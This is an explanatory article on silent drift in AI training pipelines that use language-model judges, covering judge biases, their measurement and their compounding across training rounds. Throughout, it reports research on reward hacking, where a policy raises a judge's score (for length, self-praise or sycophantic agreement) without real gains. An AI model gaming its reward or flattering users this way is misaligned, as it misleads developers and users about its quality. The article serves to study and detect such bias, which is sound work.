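# Silent drift in AI training pipelines that use automated judges without human review

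## How models come to be trained on another model's judgments

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text. Its developers then shape how it answers people through post-training, much of which depends on knowing which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Good human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have increasingly used another language model to make them. When a model supplies the preferences or scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

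Model judges agree with people often enough to be useful, but they also err in consistent directions. A judge that slightly overrates long answers, for instance, can make the model it trains a little wordier with each round of training, while the judge's scores keep rising. This is an example of *silent drift*, in which a model's behaviour changes over repeated training in a way that nobody intended and that the pipeline's own scores do not show.

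### One prompt through one round

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain inflation to a teenager. The *policy*, which is the model in training, writes several different answers. The *training judge*, which may be the same model or a different one, reads the answers along with written instructions and either scores each answer or picks the better of two. Training on these judgments changes the policy's weights, and the updated policy answers the next batch of prompts. One cycle of generating, judging and training is a *round*. A pipeline can run through several rounds, each over thousands of prompts, without a person reading any of the judgments.

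*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) documents such a cycle. A model built on Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt. Given a different prompt, the same model then graded each answer from 0 to 5. Its grades varied, so it graded every answer three times and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a *preference pair*, meaning two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. If the two scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair. The first batch contained 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

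Those pairs went into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here π(w) is the probability that the policy gives to the preferred answer, π₀(w) is the same probability under a frozen reference copy of the model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the frozen copy; Yuan and colleagues used 0.1. Minimizing the loss widens the policy's margin between the two answers relative to the frozen copy's margin. The judge's verdict affects the loss only by determining which answer is labeled *w*, so a preference for *w* based on its length gives DPO the same label as one based on its accuracy.

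### Constitutions, self-judging and rubrics

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the early template for much of this work. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to criticize, revise and compare answers. A separate reward model learns from that feedback and then stays fixed while the policy trains against it. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, the two performed about equally well. The main argument for automated judges is that they give similar results at a low cost per label.

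Self-rewarding models use the policy as its own judge instead of a fixed reward model. Yuan and colleagues argued that a frozen judge limits what the policy can learn, whereas a policy that judges its own outputs might get better at both generating and judging. Their paper became the usual reference for the idea, but its evidence is limited. They called the results preliminary and noted that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting". The first iteration was ordinary supervised training on seed data, so only two trained on self-judged pairs.

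Rubric-based training is used for tasks such as writing a short story or answering a health question, where a program can't check the result as it can with mathematics or code. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge scores each answer against criteria written in ordinary language and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), a study of long-form writing, the model being trained produces eight candidates for each segment of a text, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the segments from 0 to 5 on each of three dimensions.

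### Where people still enter

Few training pipelines lack human review at every stage. Before using their model as a judge, Yuan and colleagues trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of prompts and answers. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only those in which the model's scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had. After training, they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer.

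People also write the judge's instructions, and the wording greatly affects its judgments. With one prompt, the starting model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs; with another, which also used a five-point scale, it agreed on 26.6%. The better prompt gives its fourth point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". Whoever wrote the prompt put this stylistic preference into the judge, and training will reinforce it as strongly as it reinforces correctness.

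Increasingly, models draft the rubrics too. *RUBAS* (2026), on safety training for AI agents, used 200 training examples to compare rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model with a version that people had revised. The scoring patterns broadly matched, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter because people had mostly tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague. The GPT-5.1 rubrics came closest to the human version, which the researchers used to justify producing rubrics at scale with GPT-5.1. Any leniency left in those rubrics then goes into the reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics. That model earns part of its reward when its rubric ranks a report that people preferred above one they rejected, and this is the only part of the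 reward based directly on human comparisons.

The training loops that come closest to running without people are in research. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside tasks or labels, but its judge starts from an existing reward model and so is still influenced by earlier preference data.

### What laboratories disclose

Commercial developers describe a more mixed approach. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi assistant, says its K2 model acts as its own critic, giving rubric-based feedback on tasks that no program can verify. According to Nain's *Kimi K2*, a secondary summary of the technical report, some of the rubrics are human-annotated, and the critic first learned from open-source and in-house preference data.

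DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has gone further in merging the two roles. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the model being trained grades answers against rubrics, and training improves its answering and grading together. The developers say this design needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but they don't give a number.

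Human involvement is easier to see in *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's reward combines fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges. Annotation vendors help write mathematics and science problems, people filter role-play data, and experts write example answers to anchor the model's style. The developers include these expert answers because optimizing purely on model-generated ones tends to converge on recognizably "model-like" writing, which is often verbose or formulaic. This is a report of drift from people who build such systems, but they give no measurement of it.

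*Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is the best-documented case of a preference stage with hardly any human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the make-up of Olmo 3's DPO data. A GPT judge labelled 125,000 pairs. Another 125,000 were labelled without a judge, by a rule that marked the answer from a large model (Qwen3-32B) as better than the answer from a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B). People ranked none of the pairs in these two groups. A further 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations.

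The same study found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user asserts, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the rule-made pairs alone. So preference data that nobody reads can introduce an unwanted habit even when no judge is involved.

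All four pipelines routinely use language models as judges, and at least one ran a large preference stage without human rankings. None of the four accounts describes a released model made without any human involvement. Drift stays silent only if nobody reads a sample of the newest policy's answers between rounds, and the descriptions of the reward stage do not establish whether anyone does. A laboratory may employ raters for evaluation and leave them out of its account of training, or it may have no such raters. Four developers who chose to publish are also a poor sample of the industry, and outsiders have no basis for judging those who publish no comparable account.

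### Quality, bias and noise

A simple equation makes the problem easier to see:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Wang and colleagues treat a rubric judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. True quality is how well the answer does the task. A *judge bias* is a systematic tendency to reward some feature more or less than informed people would, and the bias term is the combined effect of these tendencies on a particular answer. Noise is whatever varies at random from one grading to the next. Only the total score is observable. Even human ratings only approximate true quality, because they have biases and noise of their own.

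Averaging repeated gradings reduces random error but not bias, which is the same in every grading. If a single grading has random error with standard deviation σ, the mean of *k* independent gradings has random error with standard deviation σ/√k, so the three gradings that Yuan and colleagues averaged cut it to about 58% of its original size.

Averaging repeated gradings can make a biased judge prefer the worse answer more often. Suppose a concise answer has a true quality of 3.2 and a padded one 3.0, and the judge adds 0.5 for length. The expected scores are then 3.2 and 3.5. If each grading also has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, a single grading of each answer puts the padded one ahead about 64% of the time. Averaging three gradings raises that to 73%, and averaging a hundred makes it practically certain, because averaging removes the random error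 that sometimes put the better answer ahead. The verdicts also become more consistent, so a developer who checks only for consistency will see an improvement.

Collecting more AI labels does not remove the judge's bias. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write *g* for the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers and *g̃* for the probability that the AI judge does. Bias is any difference between them. More AI labels give a better estimate of *g̃*, but the goal is to estimate *g*. Xia and colleagues also warn that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set does not, in general, correct the bias. For example, if people and the judge label similar pairs, adding 1,000 human labels to 99,000 AI labels leaves 99% of the difference in place.

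Combining several judges helps somewhat more, because the others can outweigh one judge's quirk. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge on the median score of several frontier models to reduce the noise from any one of them. The median still reflects any tendency that most of those models share. The stricter human rubrics in *RUBAS* suggest that leniency may be such a tendency.

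### How the error moves from round to round

Training can move a policy toward a judge's bias even if the judge never changes. The fixed reward model in Constitutional AI is a clear example of such a judge. In standard reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the reference model, the best attainable policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), up to a normalizing constant, where β is the weight of the penalty, as Xia and colleagues set out. If two answers are equally good but the judge's bias adds 0.05 to one answer's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1, that policy raises the favoured answer's odds relative to the other by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so the policy produces more of the answers that the judge overrates. If this raises the score without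 improving performance on the task, it is called *reward hacking*.

The judge itself can change as well. In self-rewarding training each new policy is also the next judge, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes joint training of the same kind. A score of 4 in the third round need not then mean what it meant in the first. The change may be for the better: in the 2024 experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs for the first model to 81.7% for the third. But the test used human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset, collected before any of this training. It shows how well the third judge ranks that older material, which is weak evidence about its handling of the much longer answers that the third policy had begun to write. (And among answers to which the judge gave a perfect 5, the share that people also ranked highest slipped from 44.3% to 43.2% between the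 second model and the third.)

Biased outputs can be reused as training data. Kimi describes an AI judge that filters simulated tool-use sessions, and the sessions that pass are used for further training. In the last stage of post-training for *GLM-5*, checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers for the final model. This is meant to restore skills that later training had eroded. A teacher that has become verbose can presumably pass on its verbosity along with those skills. Replacing the judge at this point does not remove the verbosity from the data, so the next model will learn it by imitation.

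All of this can happen at once in a self-rewarding pipeline, because one model writes the answers, grades them and supplies the next round's examples. Chu and colleagues warn that training on self-judged pairs therefore risks reinforcing the judge's own biases.

### Why a rising win rate settles nothing

Developers often track progress by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new policy's answer to a baseline's. By the score equation, each preference reflects the difference in quality between the two answers plus the difference in bias. If the win rate rises under a fixed judge, either difference could have grown, and the win rate alone cannot show which. If the judge has changed, the new win rate is not comparable with earlier ones, and the number does not show that the judge changed. With recycled data, the baseline may be last round's policy and have the same habit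 as the new one. The bias then nearly cancels in the comparison, so both policies can be far from the original model without the win rate showing it.

A judge from another company is better than having a model judge itself, but it may share the same bias. With GPT-4 as evaluator, the win rate of three successive self-rewarding models against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%, while their average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues noted the known link between length and estimated quality, and left open whether reward hacking can occur in their framework. Their small blind comparison also found that the models improved, so some of the gain was probably real. However, it used only fifty prompts with the authors as raters, which is too little to establish how much was real, and human readers may favour length too.

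*Breaking the Long Horizon* defends using one judge throughout on the grounds that any systematic bias affects all the compared methods equally and so does not confound their ranking. The judge does apply the same scoring rule to every method, but the answers of a method that is better at raising the judge's score may also pick up more of the judge's bias, and the method's rank will then reflect that bias as well as its effectiveness. The researchers repeated the evaluation with a Qwen model as a *reference judge*, a second model that scores the same outputs as a check and never trains the policy, and the methods ranked in the same order. This check guards against errors peculiar to Gemini but not against errors that Gemini and Qwen share.

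Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced a bias by adding a bonus for self-praise when they trained a small model to follow instructions. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. But when they trained on health questions instead, the same bonus lowered the Arena-Hard score.

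## Measuring a judge's biases before training starts

A developer can measure a suspected bias before any training by showing the judge two equally good answers that differ in one respect. If the answers differ only in length, and the judge picks the longer one more often than people do, the surplus is bias. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the features that the judge might overrate or underrate.
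2. For each feature, build pairs of answers that differ in that feature and in as little else as possible.
3. Put every pair to the judge in both orders.
4. Run the judge with the model version, instructions and settings that the pipeline will use.
5. Have people choose between the same answers, and compare their choices with the judge's.

### Choosing the features

Published lists of biases are a reasonable starting point for choosing what to test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Other possible biases have little to do with wording. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, or answers written by itself or a related model, or it may react to an author's name or an old score in its prompt. The judge's own instructions can suggest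 further biases to test. For example, Yuan and colleagues' grading prompt gave a point for sounding like an AI assistant, which is reason enough to test whether the judge favours that tone.

Each feature has to be described narrowly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. It chose the longer answer every time. When the extra words were obvious filler, it marked the longer answer down. A developer who had tested only filler would have concluded that this judge penalizes length.

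### Why a correlation with length proves nothing

Without the pairs, a positive correlation between answer length and the scores the judge has already given is ambiguous. The judge may reward length, or the longer answers may contain more of what the user asked for.

More data of the same kind won't settle which it is. Xu and colleagues prove this with a standard model of pairwise choice:

P(judge picks a over b) = σ( θ_a − θ_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ )

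Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The constant c is the judge's bonus for elaboration, and κ is its bonus for whichever answer comes first. If c is 1, adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and setting c to 0 leaves every probability unchanged. A judge biased toward elaboration would therefore pick elaborate answers just as often when all the answers are equally good as a judge without that bias would when the elaborate answers are better.

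The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges. Moving c by as much as 1 in either direction changed the fit by 0.0000 nats (a nat is a unit of log-likelihood), and the largest sets, with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, were no more informative. They then reanalysed the same verdicts using the fact that each text appeared in a terse and an elaborate version with the same underlying quality. The evidence about c rose from zero to 10.8 nats with 8 texts and 172.7 nats with 40.

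Both explanations occur in practice. LLMBar is a benchmark of answer pairs with human verdicts, and some of its subsets make the worse answer superficially attractive. On one of these subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was the right choice only 13% of the time. On the benchmark's ordinary pairs the figures were 55% and 56%, so its preference for length there was legitimate. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries did tend to get higher ratings. When Xu and colleagues treated length as bias on that data, the share of the best summaries that they recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

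### Building the pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made each pair by having a language model rewrite an answer twice. The first rewrite added the feature, for instance by making the answer more technical, and the second took the feature back out of the first rewrite. The judge then compared the two rewrites. The researchers left the original answer out of the comparison because a rewriting model also changes other things, such as polish and tone, and most of those side effects appear in both rewrites.

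Some side effects remain. For example, making an answer vaguer usually removes information too, so the two versions are no longer equally good. The last step therefore compares the judge's choices with people's choices rather than with an even split. If people also prefer the specific answer, the judge should prefer it as often as they do.

Xu and colleagues controlled quality more tightly, but with somewhat less realistic answers. They assembled the answers from a bank of true and false statements, defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and added elaboration independently of quality.

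A simple control can show whether a judge favors longer answers for their length or for their completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of pairs: an answer with a padded version of itself, and a comprehensive answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors only length picks the longer answer in both cases, while a judge that favors quality picks it only when the shorter one is missing something. Of five judges, a Claude model came closest to the second pattern, picking the complete answer over the cut one 96% of the time and slightly favoring unpadded answers over padded ones. There were only 25 truncated pairs, so small differences between judges on this control mean little.

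### Swapping the order and fixing the settings

Position bias can be larger than any other effect in the test. Xu and colleagues fitted κ for fifteen judges. Their estimates imply that, given two equally good answers, DeepSeek-chat would pick the one shown first about 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 80% of the time. If the longer answer always came second, DeepSeek-chat would appear strongly biased toward longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 toward shorter ones.

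Showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant preference for position. When the judge's choice changes with the order, the simplest rule is to give each answer half a vote. The developer should also record how often this happens, because a judge that chooses mostly by position will show little of any other bias and may look fair. Swapping the order does not correct length bias. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote over both orders found no more of the truly best answers than simply counting wins.

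The test should also use the same settings as the pipeline. At a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output more random, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again. If the pipeline averages three gradings, the test should average three too.

### Labels and earlier scores in the prompt

A judge's prompt often contains text besides the question and the answers, and this extra text can change the score. This kind of bias is the easiest to test, and the test needs no human labels. The developer gives the judge the same answer with and without the extra text. Because the answer is the same, a difference in quality can't explain a difference in score.

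Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how authorship labels affect the scores given by ten judges. The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients, which the same ten models had picked from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost the same without labels. Then they told the judge that a selection was its own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale relative to the "other" label. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores, so a developer cannot assume that a label raises scores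 on every criterion.

Earlier scores can also bias a judge, an effect known as anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score" drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

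All the random scores were low, so the experiment did not test whether a high earlier score would raise a new one. The prompt also included an attempt number, which may have caused part of the drop.

The same researchers ran a test on human-labelled messages that a company had to check for compliance. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these when it judged them without the classifier's label and 11.26% when the prompt included that label. When the researchers supplied a wrong label for messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 changed 10.18% of its previously correct judgments to match it.

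Telling the judge to ignore the earlier label prevented the loss of accuracy on that second group. In a separate test with one text, neither that instruction nor asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect on numerical scores. It is safer to leave old scores out of the prompt, because when a pipeline sends answers back for revision with the last round's score attached, one mistaken grade can influence the next.

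### What people choose on the same pairs

For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 answer pairs and took the majority. They tested four reward models and three commercial models used as judges, and reported two figures for each feature. *Skew* is how often the model chooses the answer with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority.

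Across the five features, preference models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The average hides large differences:

- For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.
- For list formatting they disagreed only about 15% of the time, since people liked the lists too.
- The commercial judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, and people chose it in about 50%.

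The 39.4% is not the size of the bias, because it counts errors in both directions. The reward models chose sycophantic answers somewhat less often than people did, yet they conflicted with the majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Errors in both directions add noise to the labels, but they push the policy toward a feature only if errors favoring it outweigh errors against it. Ties also inflate the figure. Most of the raters could call a pair a tie, and under the published definition a tied pair counts as a conflict whenever the model picks the answer with more of the feature.

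Skew relative to people is therefore more useful for predicting drift. A model's preferences can differ greatly from people's even when it learned from human choices. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators had a mild preference for jargon, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when only one did. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have exaggerated weak patterns in their data. The prompts were all single questions in English, so the figures may not apply to long conversations or other languages.

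### A worked example with 500 pairs

Suppose a developer tests a judge for length bias on 500 pairs of answers matched for quality. People choose the longer answer in 250 pairs (50%) and the judge chooses it in 310 (62%), an excess of 12 percentage points.

The confidence interval depends on how often the judge and the people disagree on the same pair, so the developer has to keep the pair-by-pair records. Say they disagree on 150 pairs. To give a net difference of 60, the judge must have picked the longer answer against people's choice in 105 of these and the shorter one in 45. With d for the share of disagreements, e for the excess and n for the number of pairs,

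standard error = √[ (d − e²) / n ] = √[ (0.30 − 0.0144) / 500 ] ≈ 0.024

The 95% interval is 12 ± 4.7 points, or roughly 7 to 17. If the two had disagreed on half the pairs, it would run from about 6 to 18. Either way the judge has a length bias, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more. (How many human labels are enough is a separate question.)

Of the judge's 500 labels, 105 favour the longer response where people did not and 45 err the other way, leaving a surplus of 60 in favour of length. In 10,000 similar training pairs, the judge would favour the longer response about 1,200 more times than people would.

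Real training pairs are rarely matched for quality, and the bias changes fewer labels when one answer is clearly better. A 62% choice rate for the longer answer on matched pairs corresponds to a bonus of about 0.49 in log-odds. If that bonus is constant, the judge will prefer the shorter answer about 65% of the time on pairs where people prefer it 75% of the time, and about 92% of the time where people prefer it 95% of the time. Close calls, where the bias changes the most labels, will be common when a policy writes several similar answers to each prompt.

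A developer who tests many features should expect false alarms. With twenty features and 95% intervals, about one will appear to bias the judge by chance, even if the judge is fair. Retesting the suspicious features on new pairs guards against this and takes little extra work.

### Does a judge favour its own answers, or are they better?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. The obvious measure is how often a model picks its own answer over one from another source, but this can overstate the bias because a strong model's answers may be better.

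When a judge prefers its own answers, those answers are often better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's verdicts with a "gold" verdict from three other models. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave its own answers a 93.0% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, close to the gold verdict's 92.4%. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3%, slightly below the gold verdict's 54.5%. But a model from the same series with 0.5 billion parameters gave itself a win rate 41.7 points above the gold figure.

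The accuracy of this method is limited by the accuracy of the gold verdict, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. The method can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the three gold models, because the subtraction cancels it out.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges preferred their own answers to others of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated answers scored within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it chose the same answer both times. The researchers then adjusted each judge's rate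 of preferring its own answers by subtracting how often it consistently chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own.

Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers when judging, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias either way, so a developer cannot assume that a judge will favour its own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

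Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the three near-zero models, made a firm choice of the designated answer in only 0.7% of comparisons, whether or not they included its own answers. It was following position or guessing, so its near-zero score doesn't show that it is fair. The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. As they define it, it counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it always equals half the judge's rate of firm choices, regardless of which answers the judge prefers. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still be measured as preferring itself.

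The matching depends on two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini, so their errors can distort it. If both overrate Claude's style, for example, Claude's "matched" answers are slightly worse than their rivals, and Claude is right to reject them. Three experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs.

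Chae and colleagues had judges rate selections from a fixed list of sentences, so that no model's phrasing could identify it. Without labels, seven of the ten judges still scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points out of 7, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, the researchers found an advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own work across all ten judges. The advantage disappeared when they dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same score. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

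Self-preference may still occur on ordinary text, because the selection experiment removed differences in style, which may cause the effect. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a common style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Taken together, the three studies most likely show that much of the apparent self-preference is a preference for a familiar writing style.

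The harm a judge's bias toward its own work does in training depends on whether the judge gives that work a flat bonus or rewards its style. If the policy writes both answers in a pair, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a flat bonus goes to both and cancels out. A bonus for style favors whichever answer has more of that style, so the policy learns to write that way. When pairs mix answers from different models, even a flat bonus affects the labels.

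### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, and then used the three large models to judge the students against one another.

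Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a share of that average. If one judge gives its student 62% and the other judge gives the same student 38%, the excess is 12 points on an average of 50, or 24%. For students trained from Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini models as the two sides, the average score fell as the relationship became more distant:

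| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's output (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's output (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Not every pair of judges shows leakage. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both student models tested. Because the measure uses no human judgments, it can show that two judges differ in favor of their own students, but not which judge is more accurate.

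The score was lower, at 5.2%, when the big models only labelled preference pairs for DPO and did not write the answers. This is the most relevant figure for a pipeline with an automated judge. It suggests that a judge's preferences can reach the policy through labels alone, though much more weakly than through text to imitate. The experiment used a single stage of DPO on a model first trained on human-written data, so it does not show what several rounds would do.

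Asking the judge whether it recognises its student doesn't help, because the three judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which student had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the text does contain traces of the student, and many of them are stylistic. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style of the answers, and the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

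In the first step of the procedure, the developer therefore also records which models produced the training data and which models those had learned from. A reference judge from the same series as a model that produced the data is a poor check, because it may share the preference it is meant to detect.

### Biases nobody listed, and answers nobody has written yet

These tests cover only the features on the list. A judge that rewards confident opening sentences can still pass all of them if nobody thought to test for that. Testing one feature at a time can also miss combinations. A judge might ignore headings and jargon separately but still give a higher score to an answer that has both.

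The pairs also come from answers that models write today, and training changes what the policy writes. Pairs based on the short answers from Yuan and colleagues' first model would not have shown how the judge treats the much longer answers from the third. The same is true of any habit the policy has not yet picked up. Wang and colleagues could test for self-praise because they had added the reward for it themselves, but a developer whose policy has never praised itself has little reason to build a pair that tests for it.

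## Predicting whether a bias will grow from round to round

Testing a judge before training measures a bias at one moment, such as the 12-point excess for long answers in the 500-pair example. One round of training turns that excess into a change in the policy. Whether later rounds add to this change depends largely on which model each round uses as its reference.

### How a small bonus compounds

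With a penalty of strength β, as noted earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β), up to a constant. This follows from the reward, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write for an answer *y* as

score(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward. At that best policy the reward has to be equal for all answers, because if one answer had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability toward it would raise the average. Calling the common value *c* and solving for π(y) gives

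π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( (score(y) − c) / β )

Suppose the judge adds a bonus *b* to every answer with some feature unrelated to quality, such as a closing list of tips. Quality has the same distribution in answers with and without the feature, so it cancels when the two groups are compared. Training therefore multiplies the feature's odds, meaning the ratio of answers that have it to answers that don't, by exp(b/β).

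With b/β = 0.5, the factor exp(b/β) is about 1.65. If 10% of the original model's answers have the feature, the odds are 1 to 9, and one round raises them to 1.65 to 9, a share of 15.5%. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the factor applies again each time, and after *n* rounds the odds are exp(n·b/β) times the original odds. If every round uses the original model as its reference, the factor applies only once and the share stays at 15.5%.

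| Round | Reference: original model | Reference: last policy | Last policy, bonus grows 20% a round | Last policy, bonus shrinks 20% a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 23.2% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 33.2% | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 45.1% | 61.9% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 57.5% | 82.1% | 37.4% |

When each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the bonus is constant, the share of answers with the habit rises by 5.5 points in the first round and by 12.4 in the fifth, although the judge is the same. A developer who checks only after the first round will find the habit in about one answer in six, up from one in ten, and may reasonably decide not to act.

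Five rounds with a moving reference produce the same policy as a single round with one fifth of the penalty. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore keep the policy only as close to the original model as a single round at β = 0.02 would.

Restarting each round from the original model stops both biases and gains in quality from multiplying. If the judge is fixed and training reaches the best policy, rounds two to five would only reproduce the policy from round one. Restarting makes sense when something else improves between rounds, usually the judge or the data behind it.

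The reference model and the starting weights are separate settings. In the ideal case only the reference matters, so training that starts from the last policy but measures the penalty against the original model should still end at 15.5%. Real training stops early, so the starting weights matter too. The main experiments on restarts change both settings together, so they can't show which one made the difference.

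### Estimating the growth from the first round

The formula predicts the shape of the growth well but its speed poorly. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so a bonus of just 0.05 gives b/β = 500, and the ideal policy would show the feature in almost every answer after one round. Their training stopped after 6,000 steps, long before reaching that point.

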